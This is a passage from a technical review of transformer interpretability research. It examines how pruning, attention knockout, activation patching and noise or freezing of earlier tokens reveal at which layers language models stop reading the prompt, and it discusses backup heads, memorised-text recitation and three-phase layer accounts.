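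Many of the removed blocks are probably at the top, though the method doesn't require this. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) ranks the attention layers of Mistral-7B and finds that the later ones tend to be more dispensable. Removing a block also affects every token, so the earlier tokens can't attend to one another in that block, and their own states change.

Larger models also perform well without many of their attention layers. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention layers of Llama-3-70B, and performance dropped by 1.8%. They give three reasons why attention changes the hidden states so little: it concentrates on few tokens, the tokens' vectors have become similar to one another, and its output is small. They found the same redundancy in untrained models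 with random weights. A small change to the hidden state is therefore partly due to the architecture, and doesn't by itself show that a trained model has stopped using a layer.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. A model can choose "Rome" from four cities by ranking it above three alternatives, but to write the answer, it has to rank the right token above the rest of the vocabulary at every step. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that Mistral without eight attention or feed-forward layers kept most of its performance on multiple-choice questions but collapsed on tasks requiring written answers. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) follows questions that a model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write an answer that it could still pick from the list. The high scores of models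 without half their attention layers are therefore weak evidence that those models can still write a correct answer.

Tasks with written answers also differ from one another. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removes one layer at a time, including its feed-forward block. Removing layers at certain depths, which varied between models, sharply reduced performance on maths and code, while news summaries stayed largely stable. Code performance was robust in Oh and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but those models kept every layer for the tokens they generated and lost only the upper layers' access to the prompt. Writing code may well depend on a layer's processing of the current token but not on that layer's hidden states for the problem description.

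Attention matters more when a single vector has to represent an entire text. E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B for document search, uses the last token's vector for this. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* found that E5-Mistral could no longer tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones after some of its attention layers were removed, but mostly kept this ability after losing some of its feed-forward layers. Removing attention layers had less effect on models that average the vectors of all tokens, probably because the average includes every token even if the last one hasn't attended to the others. However, *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* found that E5-Mistral was still competitive at search after substantial pruning, so the loss may depend on how many layers are removed and which ones.

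### Reciting memorised text

Upper-layer attention matters a great deal when a model recites its training data. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 memorised passages for each family. They gave the models the opening of each passage and checked whether GPT-Neo models reproduced the next 50 tokens word for word, and Pythia models the next 32.

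Instead of deleting attention in a layer, the researchers made every token attend only to itself, so that each head outputs the current token's value vector. The change in a head's output is then

$$v_n^{\ell} - a_n^{\ell} = \sum_{i<n}\alpha_{n,i}^{\ell}\,(v_n^{\ell} - v_i^{\ell})$$

Making a token attend only to itself changes little if it already does so mostly, or if the values it reads resemble its own. This method was chosen because setting the attention output to zero could make the models write gibberish. That supports the suspicion that Llemma-7B failed at sums without upper-layer attention partly because it lost the current token's own value vector. But making a token attend only to itself can also disturb it, because a head that normally puts most of its weight on the attention sink then adds the token's full value vector instead.

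In GPT-Neo-1.3B, making this change in just one layer sharply reduced recitation for many choices of layer, particularly those in the top quarter. The change hardly affected scores on four benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding, or the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. In the early layers, the same change reduced benchmark accuracy to chance and made the output incoherent. The Pythia models showed the same contrast, but it was weaker in the larger models.

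Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, and attention in the earlier layers for general ability. Their results support the claim about general ability better than the claim about memorisation. When they changed all the layers in one quarter of a model at once, exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they changed. Benchmark scores fell least when they changed the top quarter. Reciting a passage therefore seems to need attention throughout the model, while the benchmark tasks mostly don't need it near the top.

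Recitation is also harder than most of the benchmarks, which only require choosing an answer, because a recitation fails if one of 50 tokens is wrong. However, the researchers also measured how uncertain the model was about each token when the preceding text was correct, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Uncertainty still rose after changes to the later layers, so the damage isn't only an accumulation of small errors.

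### What each task needs from the history

The layer from which a model can stop using earlier tokens depends on what it needs from them. The table compares 32-layer models that were not fine-tuned to work without earlier tokens.

| Needed from the history | What the upper layers lose | Harmless from layer |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to perform (Llama-7B) | the examples, with or without the instruction | 14–18 |
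| The numbers in a sum (Llama-3-8B) | everything except the first and last tokens | 18 |
| A country, to name its capital (Llama2, Mistral, Yi) | attention altogether | 20–25 |
| A fact from documents (Llama-3.1-8B) | the prompt | 29, but not 25 |
| A sentence to translate (Llama-7B) | the prompt | never |

The figure for sums comes from Mamidanna and colleagues, who also restricted the lower layers. In the two layers where the last token could read the other tokens, they removed 59 of the 64 attention heads, and the model still got 95.5% of the sums right. Three of the most important heads each attended to a different number. The logit lens showed the answer clearly only about eight layers later, so the model seems to collect the numbers and then calculate at the last token. The restricted model was equally reliable on questions such as "What is the sum of 42 and 20?".

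In its lower layers, the same model needs some information from earlier tokens, but not the particular numbers. It could solve sums when those layers used averaged states, but it got none right when Mamidanna and colleagues let each token in those layers attend only to itself and the first token.

The numbers in a short sum are always in the same places, so the model can look them up without any other information about the problem. But in translation, which English word to read next depends on how much French the model has already written, and in HotpotQA the model often needs one fact to identify which other fact to look for. If a model first has to work out what to look for, it can only read that information in a higher layer. This would explain why translation and HotpotQA need the prompt through the most layers, although none of these experiments tests this directly. Reciting a memorised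 passage may be similar, if the model has to keep track of its exact place in the text.

Copying an exact string doesn't inherently require the upper layers to have access to the prompt. After Oh and colleagues trained their model with the prompt hidden from its top 12 layers, it found planted items in long texts as well as before. This is despite copying being the first ability to suffer when Ma and colleagues froze the history too early.

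The order in the table also depends on how the researchers removed the history. In the test on sums, the last token could always attend to the first token. In the tests on capitals, documents and whole translation prompts, the upper layers apparently lost the first token too. If the first token had stayed visible in those tests, the models might have managed without the rest of the prompt from a lower layer onward.

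## Does recovery mean the model has finished reading the history?

Recovery doesn't mean the model has finished reading the history. If a model still answers "Rome" when noise replaces its history after layer 20, the first 20 layers read enough to produce that answer. But in the unmodified model, the layers above 20 may still read the history. They may retrieve the country again, or retrieve information that changes the probabilities without changing the top answer.

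When a model succeeds despite noise, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that it already has most of the relevant information and makes little use of the history in higher layers. The experiment supports the claim about information, at least for the task tested, but not the claim about use, because a model can use something it could do without.

### What a recovery layer measures

For a given task, let $K^*$ be the lowest layer such that the model still performs normally when no layer above it gets usable information from the history. If the model performs normally with noise in the history after layer $k$, then $K^* \le k$. $K^*$ may be much lower than the lowest such $k$, because noise can also disrupt layers that don't need the history's content.

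We can't determine from $K^*$ which layers read the history in an ordinary run, since layers above it may also read the history even if that isn't necessary. We also can't determine where the model processes what it has read. The step from "Italy" to "Rome" could happen at "?" in the layers above $K^*$, or at "Italy" in the lower layers, before "?" reads anything.

### A ten-layer example

A toy model shows how far apart these layers can be. It has ten layers and answers the question about Italy as follows:

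- After layer 2, the state of "Italy" contains the country in a form that "?" can read.
- Layer 4 copies the country into the state of "?".
- Layer 7 copies it again. Later layers use this second copy only if the first is missing.
- Layers 8 and 9 turn the country into its capital.
- Every layer needs a stable first token as an attention sink. If a layer can't attend to that token, or finds noise in its place, the answer is wrong.

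Here $K^*$ is 4, as long as the first token stays available. The table gives the answer when each intervention starts after layer $k$, where $k=0$ means the embeddings.

| Intervention | $k$ = 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–9 | 10 | Recovery layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all earlier tokens | wrong | wrong | wrong | Rome | 10 |
| Noise in all but the first token | wrong | wrong | Rome | Rome | 4 |
| Freezing all earlier tokens | wrong | Rome | Rome | Rome | 2 |
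| Swapping "Italy" for "France" | Paris | Paris | Rome | Rome | 4 |
| Masking "Italy" | wrong | wrong | Rome | Rome | 4 |
| Masking all earlier tokens | wrong | wrong | wrong | Rome | 10 |

Noise makes recovery appear at layer 10, six layers too late. With noise after layer 4, the hidden state at "?" already contains the country, but layer 5 receives noise in place of the first token, which spoils the answer. The same happens at every later starting point up to layer 9. At layer 10, there is no attention left for the noise to disturb. If the first token is left intact, recovery occurs at layer 4.

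With freezing, recovery occurs at layer 2, before "?" has read the country. Layer 4 then reads the layer-2 state of "Italy", which is already good enough. The freezing curve therefore shows when the source was ready, not when the last token read it. In the capitals experiments, too, freezing became harmless several layers before swapping did.

The swap finds $K^*$ correctly, but the model is still reading the history at layer 7. After a swap at layer 4, layer 7 reads "France", but the answer doesn't change because the later layers already have "Italy". This redundancy makes reading seem to end at layer 4, three layers too early.

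If the only change is that later layers use the newer copy when there are two, the swap gives "Paris" up to layer 6 and recovers at layer 7. Masking "Italy" still recovers at layer 4, because without a second copy the model uses the first. Recovery under masking therefore shows that the model can answer without later readings, but those readings may still affect the answer when they are available, which is what swapping tests.

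Masking "Italy" in one layer at a time would miss both readings, because layers 4 and 7 can each supply the country without the other. A three-layer window would miss them too, because it can't include both layers. Masking "Italy" from the bottom up, in layers 1 to $m$, first causes a wrong answer at $m=7$, while masking from the top down first causes one on reaching layer 4. If the two directions give different layers in a real model, the model probably reads the same information more than once between those layers.

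*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this situation as an OR gate, where either component is enough. Breaking one has no effect, but restoring either one in a damaged run brings back the answer. In an AND gate, the model needs both components, so breaking either one causes an error, but restoring only one doesn't fix a run that has lost both. A question that compares the capitals of Italy and France would be an example, because the model would need to read both countries. Experiments that break a component and experiments that restore it can therefore give different lists of important layers, even when both are correct.

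### Backups in real models

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, has backups of this kind. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the effects of removing each one alone, added up.

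Measurements on the intact model hardly reveal such backups. Gong and colleagues tested how well different measures rank the eight backup heads above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best measure on the intact model scored 0.665, while measuring how much each head's effect grew after they removed the three main heads scored 0.941. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component as long as the main component is in place.

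Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these backups switch on at all. They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of that signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (none) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much other units supported the right answer. The contribution of a unit $r$ was roughly a straight line:

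$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit with $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ normally contributes −1, so it works against the answer. With the main signal removed, it contributes +1 and looks like a newly active backup, although its slope hasn't changed. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

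If this holds more widely, a component that seems to compensate is also active in the ordinary run, and the size of a disturbance matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing a state with zeros, an average or a state from another prompt removes different amounts of signal, and that these amounts vary from prompt to prompt. Replacing a state gradually, for example by moving the state of "Italy" towards that of "France" in small steps, would therefore be more informative than a single replacement. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line mainly on one-word verdicts, so it may not describe how a model compensates in a long answer.

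Compensation may also weaken as models get larger. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the name task on six Pythia models and compared them after removing the same amount of direct support for the right name, 0.5 logits (the units of the scores before softmax). The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. The larger model still had backups. After a somewhat larger loss, preventing selected heads from responding raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that distinguish living from non-living things in four models and found no strong compact backup, though the search could have missed one spread over many components.

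Some of the compensation in small models comes from "copy-suppression" heads, which attend back to a name the model is about to predict and lower its score. When the copying heads fail, the copy-suppression heads lower the right name's score by less. In an ordinary run, they subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Copy-suppression heads also read the history, so noise above layer $k$ would hide the name from them and raise its score. Accuracy could then recover, or even exceed its baseline, although the upper layers normally use the history. Llama2-7B did exceed its baseline on SQuAD when the damage began near the top, but nobody has shown that copy suppression was the reason.

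In one respect, replacing the history is a stricter test than removing a few heads. Noise after layer $k$ affects every higher layer, so a backup that needs to read the same tokens again can't recover the answer.

### Finding where information moves

Masking attention in a small window of layers, also called attention knockout, can locate the layers where the transfer happens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested the 48-layer GPT-2 with nine-layer windows and the 28-layer GPT-J with five-layer windows.

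Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in lower layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation in the prompt therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar drop in the late-middle layers of Mamba models, which use a recurrent state instead of attention.

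Geva and colleagues also found that much of the processing of the subject happens before this transfer. Early feed-forward blocks add facts about Beats Music to the state of its last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the right fact in about 70% of cases. So for factual recall, the model works out some of what the words imply before it has finished gathering them.

Knockout has limits too. A nine-layer window covers almost a fifth of GPT-2, so it shows only roughly where the model reads earlier tokens. If the model reads the same information again outside the window, the effect of the knockout may not show. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds that each knockout curve comes from a separate intervention, so a series of peaks doesn't prove that information passed through those layers in one chain.

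Activation patching instead restores true states in a damaged run to show where useful information is at each depth. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted parts of the input and then restored the true state at one position at a time. In a small ten-layer transformer trained on number sequences, restoring a corrupted position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the last token.

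Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same order, but the depth of the crossover varied by task. In the small transformer, removing all eight attention heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so a study that knocked out single layers would have missed almost all of the transfer that patching revealed.

Patching also shows that models finish some of their reading of earlier tokens very early. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models join word pieces, using splits such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The second piece is the same in both words, so at that position the model can identify the word only through attention. When they patched the output of one attention block from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's later state shifted towards "poor".

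In Llama2-7B, the attention block of the second layer (Layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) alone closed 53% of the gap between the two, more than any other single component. The same swap closed only about 6% of the gap for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the large effect is specific to joining pieces.

The number of layers a model needs to join the pieces of a word depends on how it encodes position. Across twelve models, those with rotary position encoding, which builds relative distance into attention, did most of the joining in one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten. Longer words also take more layers, because the pieces in the middle pass information along. A noise experiment on capitals can't reveal any of this, because noise at such low layers also destroys the information about which country was named.

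The model also finishes reading at different depths for different kinds of prediction. An early forum post traced about 40 prompts through the 48-layer GPT2-XL. The useful information moved to the last token at around layers 7 to 13 for fragments such as ".co.uk", 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales. The prompts that called for recitation were also easier and shorter, so these ranges don't isolate the effect of recitation.

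A difference in task may explain why Menta and colleagues found, by contrast, that recitation depends on attention in the upper layers. Their models had to reproduce dozens of tokens exactly, whereas completing ".co.uk" takes one more token after a very common opening. A model can probably do that without any information from the rest of the text.

Another informal test compared a token's state in a full prompt with its state when the model saw only the last few tokens. With five tokens of context, the two states were most similar in the lowest layers. The similarity fell until about layer 10 and then levelled off, apart from a rise in the last layer. This suggests that early layers use mostly nearby text. However, the curves for five and ten tokens fell together, so the test doesn't show that the model reads the nearest five tokens before the next five. Similarity is also weak evidence of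 how much the model uses distant text, since a distant word could change a state considerably without affecting the prediction.

### Three descriptions of the layers

If the model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then consolidates it, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe, there should be a clear boundary between the two stages. Replacing the history should ruin the output below that boundary and do almost no harm above it. If the boundary depends on the model rather than the task, it should also fall at about the same layer for recalling capitals, doing sums and writing summaries.

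*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proposes three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, tokens mix widely. From 20% to 85%, most heads attend to the first token, which limits mixing, and the tokens' states compress into a few dominant directions. In the last 15%, sharp attention returns, often to the current or previous token, and the model refines its prediction. In a 32-layer model, the second phase would start after about layer 6 and the third after about layer 27.

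The evidence for a change in the middle layers is strong. In those layers, the first token's state becomes up to thousands of times as long as the others. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first-layer feed-forward output that causes this in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token dropped from 85–100% to zero, and the compression disappeared.

The three-phase account predicts that different kinds of damage will have very different effects in a replacement experiment. Noise in the first token should do harm throughout the middle layers, because those layers rely on the sink. Noise in the other tokens should do much less harm after layer 6, although noise in the tokens just before the current one should do some harm again near the top. Swapping a country in the middle layers should rarely change the answer.

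That last prediction fails if we take "limited mixing" strictly, because models in the middle phase still read the country in the swap experiments and the numbers in the sums used by Mamidanna and colleagues.

However, the attention measurements don't rule out such readings. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token gets at least 30% of its attention on average, so up to 70% can go to other tokens. An average over all tokens can also hide a few heads that attend from the last token to one country. The three phases are better as a description of what most heads do than as a guide to when a particular fact moves between tokens.

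In the third description, dependence on the history declines gradually, at a rate that varies with the task. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports this. Early layers tend to guess common words, and later layers use more context to revise those guesses. Predictions of function words such as "of" settle early, while content words, recalled facts and reasoning take more layers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the timing also varies with the model. In logic problems, influence passed from the stated facts to the expression and then to the question, reaching the question earliest in Llama.

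Two direct tests of late reading give opposite results. In *METER* (2026), preventing Qwen3-4B from attending to the evidence from layer 25 upward did not change accuracy on any of three causal reasoning tasks. But the model made little use of the evidence at any depth on the harder tasks, so only the easiest one, which relied heavily on evidence in the lower layers, is very informative about when reading ends. By contrast, *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* reports that Qwen3-8B needs two groups of layers in its second half to copy a name. A gradual, task-dependent account is consistent with both results and with the late losses in Ma and colleagues' copying test, but it is harder to refute because it doesn't predict where a given task should recover.

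All three descriptions need to allow for information that disappears after the model has read it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just below it added. The average cosine between their outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally long, the higher layer cancels about a fifth of the lower one's. This happens mostly in the lower two thirds of the layers. A state frozen there may therefore contain additions that the next layer would have removed, which is another reason for freezing to do more harm lower down.

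The shape of an accuracy curve can't settle which description is right. Suppose each question has its own $K^*$, with a sharp boundary, and that the model always fails below it. The accuracy after a clean replacement at layer $k$ is then

$$A(k) = A_{\text{full}}\cdot P(K^* \le k)$$

where $A_{\text{full}}$ is the normal accuracy and $P$ is the share of the normally correct questions whose boundary is at or below $k$. If the boundaries are spread evenly from layer 11 to layer 30, accuracy rises steadily, although no single question recovers gradually. If they all lie at layer 20, accuracy jumps. The sharp rise on capitals may therefore mean only that the questions are nearly identical in form, and Llemma-7B's gradual rise on sums doesn't rule out a sharp boundary for each sum.

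Swapping one fact at a time and recording the layer at which each answer stops changing would distinguish these cases. If the model first gathers information and then consolidates it, that layer should be nearly the same for every question and task. If the three-phase account is right, few answers should still change after layer 6 of 32. If the layer varies widely between questions, even within one task, an average recovery layer reflects the mix of questions as much as the model.
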